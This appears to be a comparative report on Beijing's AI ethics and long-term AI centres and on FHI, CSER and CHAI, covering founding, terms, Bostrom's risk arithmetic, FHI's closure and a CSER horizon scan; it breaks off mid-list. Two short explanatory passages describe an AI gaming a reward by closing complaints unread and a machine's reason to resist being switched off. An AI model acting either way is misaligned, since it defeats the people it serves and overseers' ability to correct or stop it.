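# Beijing's long-term AI centres and Western existential-risk research centres: funding, methods, independence and influence

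## The centres compared and the terms they use

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded one of the first university groups in the field, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works only on artificial intelligence, was founded at Berkeley in 2016.

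*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about AI's gravest dangers to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, is among the better-known Chinese researchers who now speak about those dangers. (Zeng is the family name; English-language sources usually print Yi Zeng.) He leads the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which this report calls "the ethics centre", and the Center for Long-term AI, which it calls "the long-term centre".

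| Centre | Founded | Founder | Host | Stated aim | Approximate size | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics centre, Beijing | No year on its "About" page | None named; Zeng Yi is director | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI that develops for the good of "humanity and ecology" | 21 names, five of them at foreign universities | Active |
| Long-term centre, Beijing | By September 2023 | Zeng Yi | None named | None in Zeng's public profiles | Unknown; seven authors of a 2025 paper list it | Apparently active |
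| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Faculty of Philosophy, University of Oxford | Study of "big-picture questions" for civilisation | No staff since closure | Closed since April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price | University of Cambridge | Study and mitigation of existential risks | 14 to 18 | Active, inside a larger institute |
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Turning AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems | 26, not counting students | Active |

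The astronomer Rees, the Skype co-founder Tallinn and the philosopher Price set out their plan for CSER in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) announced the centre as a founding member of the new institute, which also houses the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. In September 2026 the institute still listed CSER, under its own name, as one of its three centres.

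CHAI is active. It invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), a four-day meeting on the Californian coast in June 2026. Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, who wrote many of FHI's papers, now take part in a newer discussion programme at the University of Oxford, *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, but it is not a continuation of FHI.

The evidence of present activity is weaker for the Beijing centres. It consists largely of biographies of Zeng, such as *Yi Zeng*, a profile on the website of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In August 2026 the profile still listed both directorships. Biographies like these can be out of date. CHAI's *Our People*, for example, still includes an announcement that one professor will move to Princeton in July 2018.

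The headcounts are only rough. CHAI's 26 people include ten professors, several of them at other universities, three staff, six researchers and seven research fellows. CSER's own figure of fourteen full-time staff is some years old, and the 18 names in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a directory from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), include affiliates and visitors. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Team* page lists 21 names, seven of them student fellows. Still, the three centres with usable figures are all small, closer in size to a large laboratory group than to a university department.

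The centres' subjects overlap only partly. CSER studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI, and FHI covered a still wider range, including the ethics of human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. CHAI works on one mainly technical problem. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance plans to compare the ethical principles that different countries and bodies have written for AI, build platforms that help developers avoid technical and ethical risks, and make models of "Ethical AI" with high safety and commonly accepted morality. Neither extinction nor existential risk appears in these plans, but Zeng has addressed both elsewhere, and the centre's home page includes an article on avoiding catastrophic risks from AI and a Chinese survey on whether people can and should develop "strong AI". Extreme risk is therefore one of several interests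 at the ethics centre, whereas CSER exists specifically to study it.

### The Academy, the Institute of Automation and Zeng Yi

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's national academy for the natural sciences. Like Britain's Royal Society, it elects distinguished scientists as members, but it also runs more than a hundred research institutes and its own university. Six of the ethics centre's seven student fellows study at that university.

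The Institute of Automation, one of the Academy's institutes in Beijing, was established in 1956, according to ROR (2018), a registry of research organisations. Its researchers work on subjects such as the mapping of brain networks and pattern recognition, by which computers pick out faces, speech or text. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has co-authors from the Institute's Brainnetome Center and its National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition. A third unit, a state laboratory for the control of complex systems, has about 100 faculty and 200 research staff, according to *Chinese Academy of Sciences, CASIA*, an undated page from the EtherCAT Technology Group, an industrial-networking association. If those numbers are roughly right, that laboratory alone is more than ten times the size of the ethics centre, a small group within this large engineering institute.

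The newsletter AI Safety in China lists the Institute as a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as the Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

Zeng's own research is in brain-inspired AI, which tries to build intelligent machines from what neuroscientists know about how brains work. He directs the Institute's Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab, and on its website he states a long-term goal of building artificial brains for "conscious living becomings with or beyond human-level intelligence". He was already combining this work with ethics before the present arrangement. An earlier profile, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*, lists him as deputy director of the Institute's research centre for brain-inspired intelligence and founding director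 of a centre for AI ethics and sustainable development at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate laboratory.

Zeng warns of machines more capable than people but also hopes to help build them. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, also comes to the subject as a builder of AI. The founders of FHI and CSER were two philosophers, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur, none of whom came to it by building AI. This difference in training may partly explain why the centres' methods differ, since Zeng looks for safety partly in a machine's inner design, in capacities such as empathy and a sense of self.

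The long-term centre's host institution is less clear. The *Yi Zeng* page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, places the laboratory and the ethics centre "both at the Institute of Automation" but lists the long-term centre without a host. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists "Long-term AI, China" as an affiliation separate from the laboratory at the Institute. The centre also has its own web domain, and Zeng gave an e-mail address there at the end of his slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*.

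The *Super Co-alignment* paper has sixteen authors, seven of whom list the long-term centre as an affiliation. Six of those seven also list the laboratory at the Institute, and all seven list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a city-supervised research body whose founding dean, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, is Zeng. Five of the seven, including Zeng, are also on the ethics centre's team page. The paper thus presents the long-term centre as a separate organisation, but largely the same group of researchers works under several names. The affiliations do not show whether the centre has its own premises, employees or budget. It existed by September 2023, when TIME (2023) described a public-opinion survey that Zeng had carried out as part of his work there.

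### Five terms

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from one of the centres compared here, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI counts existential risk, global catastrophic risk, longtermism and AI alignment among the ideas it helped to start, though other people contributed to all of them. Another term, superintelligence, is the title of a book Bostrom published in 2014. Researchers in Beijing now use several of these terms, sometimes with slightly different meanings.

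An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng, in a briefing to the UN Security Council, spoke of a risk in both the short and long term that AI would replace humankind and cause its extinction. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns for a halt to the race towards superhuman AI.) The definition also covers disasters that humanity survives. A worldwide dictatorship would count, even if it killed nobody, if its surveillance were so complete that no later generation could overthrow it.

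A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. If a pandemic killed one person in ten and the survivors rebuilt their societies within a century, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. In practice the two are hard to separate, because nobody knows in advance which disasters would allow recovery. CSER's aims cover both kinds of risk. It wants to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", and a collapse might last a few generations or be permanent.

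Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task, one that would surpass the best scientists, generals, programmers and negotiators at their own work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Zeng and his co-authors take their definition from Bostrom's book, along with his comparison to gorillas, whose survival now depends more on humans than on gorillas. They add that gorillas have no effective way to shape what people do, while people can still shape the mechanisms of a superintelligence before it exists, and they think people have a duty to do so.

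The danger Bostrom had in mind follows from a failure of alignment and need not involve malice. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. For example, a company might reward a program for every customer complaint it closes, and the program might learn to close them unread. It would then earn the reward without helping customers. If the program is weak, someone notices and corrects the reward. But according to CHAI's *About* page, people cannot predict the solutions that a machine more capable than themselves will find, and some of those solutions might do irreversible harm. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described CHAI's remedy at the launch as training systems to work out what a person really wants instead of relying on the systems' initial programming alone.

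Here usage in Beijing differs from usage in Berkeley. Zeng and his co-authors argue that aligning AI with human values in one direction will not be enough for a superintelligence, and that human values must also change as people and machines shape shared values together. They call this "super co-alignment". It is part of what Zeng calls symbiosis, a future in which people, other living things and advanced AI live together and benefit one another. A sceptic could reply that letting the machine help set the values weakens the standard, because its agreement with them is then poor evidence that it is safe. Zeng and his co-authors partly guard against this by leaving the ultimate decision to people.

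Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. FHI's description of itself, as reproduced in the Center for the Governance of AI's *About us*, starts from the premise that humanity "has the potential for a long and flourishing future". Longtermists argue from the number of people who could live in that future. If humanity lasted another million years, or 10,000 centuries, with ten billion births in each century, the future would hold 10<sup>14</sup> people. A measure that lowered the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million would then be worth, in expectation, 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million lives. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities, and some deny that people who are never born lose anything.

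A person can fear human extinction without being a longtermist, because extinction in the coming decades would kill everyone now alive. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports such a near-term fear from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and gave the estimate as his personal view of the next ten years. In the name of the Center for Long-term AI, "long-term" describes a stage of the technology rather than a commitment to longtermism, and Zeng's profiles do not connect the centre with that moral doctrine.

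### Four questions and two limits

The centres can be compared by who funds them, what methods they use, how independent they are of the state, and whom they have influenced. These points are connected, since a donor or ministry may favour some methods over others, and closeness to government may give a centre influence but limit its freedom to criticise.

There is more evidence about the Western centres than about the Beijing ones. CHAI names its sponsors, and Russell and his staff described a single year of its work in a *Progress Report* (2023). FHI left an oral history and a long list of papers. The ethics centre describes itself in a few paragraphs that give no founding year or sponsor. This gap leaves the Beijing centres' funding and staffing uncertain, but it isn't evidence that they are secretive or inactive.

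Three university centres, two English and one Californian, also cannot represent "the West". They leave out continental Europe, AI companies and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and they are not fully separate, since CHAI lists both FHI and CSER among its partners. Zeng's two centres likewise cannot represent Beijing. Singer and colleagues place the intellectual and organisational centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association at Tsinghua University, where neither of Zeng's centres is based.

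## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

FHI started with three years of funding but ran for almost nineteen years. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff just before the pandemic. The fullest account of its work is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its earliest recruits. Sandberg warns that the report is an oral history from some of the members and is neither unbiased nor complete.

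### How FHI chose its questions

FHI's researchers looked for questions that mattered to humanity's future and that hardly anyone was studying. They invented the concepts they needed to discuss a question, published enough to show that progress was possible, and drew other people in. Once the topic had a field of its own, they moved on to another. In April 2006 Bostrom called this agenda "opportunistic", meaning that the group would take up questions that it could analyse and on which new insight would help humanity most.

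FHI's early work included the ethics of human enhancement. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about ways of improving people's thinking. By about 2010 the group had published papers, reports and books on the subject, and the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions. Most of the researchers had come to think that AI and global catastrophes mattered more, and they moved on. Sandberg admits that in its early years the institute sometimes did less relevant research just to pay its bills.

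FHI's work on AI grew out of a book about existential risk in general, which Bostrom began in 2009 with one chapter on AI. He found the dangers of superintelligent machines, especially machines able to improve themselves, much deeper than he had expected, and the chapter grew into a separate book. A study group discussed his drafts and wrote papers of its own. FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first AI conference, in January 2011, and took on two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and it became a bestseller.

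Some concepts from this period are now standard in AI safety. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that machines with very different goals would tend towards the same dangerous behaviour. For example, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. In 2017 FHI added an AI governance team, which became the institute's largest and left the university in 2021 as an independent centre.

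Other concepts apply well beyond AI. An "information hazard" is true information that could do harm if it spread. The "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described, arises when many well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and each must decide whether to publish the recipe. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. The remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the group's judgement, or for all of them to set up a body that decides jointly.

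FHI offered most researchers contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg thinks this allowed the institute to take chances on unusual people. He also concedes that FHI was often not the only early group on a topic, and that outside associates did much of the field-building. His examples are mostly topics that flourished, as one would expect in a final report. One project that fitted less well studied how shared computer models could spread the same error through the insurance industry. FHI later passed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

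### Bostrom's grid of risks

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), explained why extinction deserved more attention than FHI's other subjects. He began by sorting bad outcomes by their scope, or how many people they affect, and their severity, or how badly they affect them. These are his examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
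| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | X: existential risk |

A trans-generational harm affects many generations, and a pan-generational one affects all or nearly all future generations. "Crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Risks grow more serious towards the bottom right of the table, if their probability stays the same. In an earlier paper, *existential risks*, from 2002, Bostrom had simply put X on risks that were global and "terminal". The later rows distinguish a world tyranny that soon collapses from one that lasts for ever. (Researchers in Beijing have since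 revised the grid.)

The place of genocide in Bostrom's grid is open to dispute. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the earth permanently, and so threaten the whole species. Bostrom could answer that a genocidal regime with permanent control of the world would fall under X, but the grid still ranks the destruction of one people below a harm of equal severity to everyone.

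Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes. He defines each in relation to "technological maturity", a state in which civilisation has come close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
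- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity but loses most of the possible value for good. Unconscious machines might replace people, for instance, and leave a rich world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whether or not it still belongs to our species. Our replacement by greatly altered descendants therefore need not be a catastrophe, and he suggests that permanently preventing it might be one. Someone who values the human species as it is now would classify these outcomes differently. Bostrom accepts that the last two classes depend on value judgements. Greaves later considered, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, whether philosophers could define the idea in more purely descriptive terms.

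### The value of a small cut in risk

Bostrom starts from an argument by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much worse than the step from peace to 99 per cent, although most people think the opposite. His reason was that killing everyone would also destroy the rest of human history, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

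To put a number on that loss, Bostrom makes some simplifying assumptions. A normal life has positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one. It makes no difference when a person lives, or whether that person already exists. Suppose that a billion people can live on Earth at any time, for a billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. Then:

- 10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years = 10<sup>18</sup> years of life
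- 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>16</sup> lives
- one millionth of one percentage point = 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>
- 10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

This is the same expected gain as in the earlier example of longtermist reasoning, but from a cut in risk a hundred times smaller. Bostrom regards this as the cautious version, since it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers. With those included he arrives at 10<sup>52</sup> possible lives. If that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and the cut in risk is only 10<sup>−20</sup>, the expected gain is still 10<sup>30</sup> lives. (Bostrom's text gives 10<sup>20</sup>, a slip that understates his own case.)

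From this he derives "maxipok", a rule of thumb that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does not claim the rule is absolute, because people also have other moral aims.

### Objections and replies

One worry is that a large enough possible payoff can make almost any gamble look wise. Bostrom wrote about this problem in 2009, under the name "Pascal's mugging". In his example, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. However unlikely he is to pay, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom concedes that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value, but he sets those problems aside.

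His defenders can reply that the danger itself is not improbable. According to Bostrom, people who have examined the question typically put existential risk in this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and a joint effort by many governments might lower that by a percentage point. This is a good defence of large programmes, but a weaker one for a single donor or researcher, whose effect on the risk may be minute.

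The calculation also gives a person who may never be born the same weight as one alive today. Many philosophers deny that creating happy people is good in itself. If only the eight billion people now alive count, and we ignore how long they might live, reducing the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−8</sup> saves about 80 lives in expectation instead of a hundred million. James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon.

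Bostrom answers that even people who reject his way of counting have reasons to prevent extinction. Most people alive today would probably want humanity to continue, and we may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. The philosopher Robert Adams wrote of loyalty to the human future as a shared project. Bostrom adds that we should keep humanity's options open because we may be wrong about what is valuable. These are good reasons to avoid extinction, but they do not establish that tiny cuts in risk outweigh everything else. Bostrom accepts that the priority varies between moral theories.

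*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) makes a more damaging criticism from within Bostrom's own moral framework. It accepts for the sake of argument that every future life counts, but disputes the number of lives. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people will exist only if humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting the full billion years would require *r* to be below two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than common estimates for this century. A cut in extinction risk that looks negligible over the whole period can thus require an enormous cut in the risk in every century.

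At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected number of future lives also shrinks, from Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup>. On those assumptions, lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> without changing later risks would add only about 50 lives in expectation. Thorstad also points to falling birth rates. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, even without a catastrophe.

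The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. Once people have settled other planets, a disaster on one of them could not kill everyone. A mature civilisation would also have superintelligent advice and fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. If he is right, most of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives can be counted again. The argument therefore depends on a forecast that the risk will fall in later centuries, which is at least as hard to check as the forecast that it is high in this one.

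The whole field shares that difficulty, because nobody has a record of technological civilisations dying out against which to compare a forecast of extinction. Bostrom agrees that no rigorous statistical method yields a probability for the largest risks, and that the estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. But he argues that ignorance is no reason for calm, since it is not safe to enter a cave if you cannot tell whether it contains a hungry lion.

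FHI's researchers found some indirect checks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on the rate at which natural disasters drive humanity to extinction. Their result is a strong reason to think that human-made dangers are greater. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied reassurances that particle accelerators would not destroy the planet, and pointed out that a safety analysis may contain a mistake. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is badly flawed, in which case the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. This is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, although the corrected figure also rests on guesses.

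FHI surveyed experts about AI, and Sandberg reports that the surveys found little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt them as forecasts. He thinks the rapid progress of AI since the 2010s has partly vindicated FHI's early interest. That progress shows the topic was worth studying, but it does not test the claim that AI could cause extinction. It is also hard to measure whether such research lowers the danger. Bostrom warned that clumsy precautions, such as oppressive security measures, could raise it.

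### The closure

The dispute that ended FHI was mainly about administration. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute deposited its final report (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) in Oxford's research archive on 12 April 2024 and closed four days later.

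Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and they jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford". Hiring a senior person from outside philosophy was nearly impossible. Limits on hiring left much of FHI's largest grant unspent. During the freeze, the lead researchers and most of the promising younger ones left.

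*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), by the journalist Tom Ough, gives a less one-sided account and reports that the university found FHI difficult to deal with. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the official e-mail system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became CSER's founding executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. By then FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

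There was discontent inside the institute too. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Senior staff later discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but none of this succeeded.

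In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an e-mail he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, at the age of 23, after learning that a critic, Émile P. Torres, had found it. He had written in it that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, said that he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence. In the apology he repudiated the e-mail, blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and wrote that the question of genetic causes was outside his expertise. Critics, including some people at FHI, objected to the apology as well. Torres and others saw the episode as evidence that longtermism had eugenic motives. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as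 sincere.

The e-mail cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the e-mail came to light. It is less clear whether it influenced the decision not to renew the contracts. According to Ough, Bostrom asked the university and was told that it had not, and that the reason was Oxford's lack of administrative capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted this account, but has said publicly only that it regularly reviews how it organises its research and decided to close the institute after such a review.

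Ough's evidence is uneven. He spoke to many former members of FHI, but the faculty's chair declined an interview and the university answered his detailed questions with its general statement. He notes that the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute with similarly broad interests, was still operating under the same faculty when he wrote. This suggests that bureaucracy alone did not make FHI's position impossible, although that institute's work was closer to conventional philosophy.

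Sandberg leaves out the e-mail, the suspension and Cotton-Barratt's letter, but his list of FHI's failures overlaps with much of what the critics told Ough. He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and handled its growth from a small, informal group rather badly. He recommends that anyone who wants to found a successor shield eccentric researchers from the university's bureaucracy as far as possible, but without ignoring its politics.

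## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge

Unlike FHI, which moved from one neglected question to the next, CSER has kept to a fairly stable list of topics: biological and environmental dangers, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Its researchers also study nuclear war.

CSER studies these dangers together because several of them could do harm in the same way. In *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, says that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, could all cause food shortages. A government that prepares for food shortages is therefore better protected against all three. Most centres in the field work on a single danger, and Feder counts CSER among only a handful that take on several.

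CSER and FHI also differ in the emphasis of their arguments. Bostrom, at FHI, reasoned from the enormous value that extinction would destroy. CSER's researchers spend more of their time on how a disaster would unfold, which institutions would fail, and where somebody could step in, though FHI also used evidence such as fossils and surveys.

CSER's methods are practical. It has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Feder, some of its researchers have worked inside government agencies on arms control and internet regulation, and the centre has taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae called it "eye-opening" that the leaders so readily agreed to buy additional kinds of weapons. Her anecdote illustrates CSER's interest in how sensible people come to make dangerous decisions. In 2025 the centre began a one-year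 master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class, about 30 students from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026.

Martin Rees, a co-founder, told Feder that his worst fears are an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks. He said that others can detect a nuclear weapons programme, but one person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. One of CSER's best-documented studies is also about biology.

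### A horizon scan of biological engineering

Horizon scanning is a structured procedure in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging threats and, in many scans, opportunities. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) covered both. It used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), a recent form of the Delphi technique, in which experts make anonymous judgements, learn what the others think and then judge again.

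Six organisers recruited 38 participants from six continents, 23 from the natural sciences and 15 from the humanities and social sciences. Half had taken part in an earlier scan in 2017. The organisers asked each participant for two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact", and each issue had to be fairly narrow. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), the published account of the earlier scan, explains why. A topic as broad as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many smaller issues, so it tends to score higher than any one of them. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 issues remained.

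The participants then had about three weeks to give every issue a score from 0 to 1,000, without using the same score twice. The score stood for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact. They also noted whether they had heard of the issue before. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − the participant's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the participant's scores

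The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores are spread. Suppose one participant's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, and she gives an issue 700. A harsher colleague's scores average 300 with a standard deviation of 50, and he gives the same issue 350. Each score is one standard deviation above that person's average, so both become z = 1 and count equally. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the 41 issues with the highest averages.

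Before the next round, they assigned each issue at least two "cynics", who read up on it. Twenty-five of the participants met in Cambridge on 9 October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until at least three others had. Everyone then scored the issue again, still anonymously and with no need to agree. The group kept the top 20 issues.

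The organisers had also secretly appointed four participants as devil's advocates so that the group would not discard unlikely but important possibilities too early. They told two to propose more speculative issues at the start and the other two to argue against the dominant view at the workshop.

Kemp and colleagues published the 20 issues without ranking them, because they thought a ranking would make the scores seem more precise than they were. They grouped the issues by when each would matter most, with five within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six after ten years. Several are plainly dangerous. "Cloud labs", which use robots to run experiments that customers order over the internet, may never check what an experiment is for. Better protein design could produce new medicines, but also agents more lethal than existing ones. Governments could make a population more submissive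 with new drugs that act on the brain, and police use of such drugs could weaken the ban on chemical weapons.

Other issues on the list, such as pig organs for transplant patients and plants that clean polluted soil, are hardly threats to humanity. Another of these is the growing power of philanthropists over life sciences research, which worried participants because private donors face less public oversight than government funders. CSER itself takes money from private foundations. The scan therefore looked for important changes of any kind, and Kemp and colleagues suggest that a future one could concentrate on catastrophic risks.

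### What expert judgement can establish

The workshop changed the result substantially. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues conclude that discussion shifted people's views. It probably did, but 13 of the people invited to score in the first round were absent from the second, so some of the change may come from having different voters. The new scores also may not be more accurate than the old ones.

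The evidence on the devil's advocates is similar. Four of the nine issues they proposed at the start reached the final list, compared with about a quarter of the issues on the list of 83. With only nine issues, the difference could easily be luck.

The scan was less successful at finding unfamiliar issues. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, almost the same share as for the list of 41. A scan like this seems less suited to discovering new warnings than to collecting those that specialists already have and passing them to people who have not heard them, which is still useful. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that experts know of developments that nobody has yet put online, and can notice an issue before it has a name that a search program could look for. Automated searches cover far more material,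 but somebody has to choose the keywords and remove irrelevant results.

The single score is a more serious weakness, at least for the study of extinction. A new virus with a tiny chance of killing most of humanity could get the same score as a new crop that will almost certainly raise harvests by a few per cent, and nobody could recover either probability from the score. The organisers considered asking for separate scores and for estimates of uncertainty, but decided that separate scores would be a burden with little benefit and that experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty.

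The list also depends on who takes part. Most participants came from rich countries, and the workshop lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that industry, policymakers and local communities were underrepresented. They attribute the substantial differences between the 2017 and 2020 lists to new participants, a wider definition of bioengineering and real changes in research.

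Critics of the Delphi technique say it gives people unjustified confidence in subjective judgements. Kemp and colleagues answer that somebody has to judge when there are no data, and that a structured procedure improves on an unstructured one. They cite a review which found that one long-term Delphi study of health care had been right on 14 of 18 issues. That is encouraging, but it concerns another field, and the figure means little unless we know how many of the 18 an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. They also mention that scans in conservation identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before either caught the public's attention. A fair assessment of that record would also count the issues on the same lists that came to nothing.

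### How a catastrophe spreads

A horizon scan produces separate issues, so CSER's researchers needed a way of sorting disasters to see what they have in common. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposed one. According to a note in the 2024 reprint, the classification has provided a framework for much of CSER's research.

Bostrom's grid sorts harms by how many people they affect and how badly. Avin and colleagues sort disasters by how they happen, and divide each into three parts:

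- **The critical system.** This is any system whose disturbance beyond some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. The systems range from physical ones, through the cells and organs of the body, to ecosystems and technical systems such as food supply.
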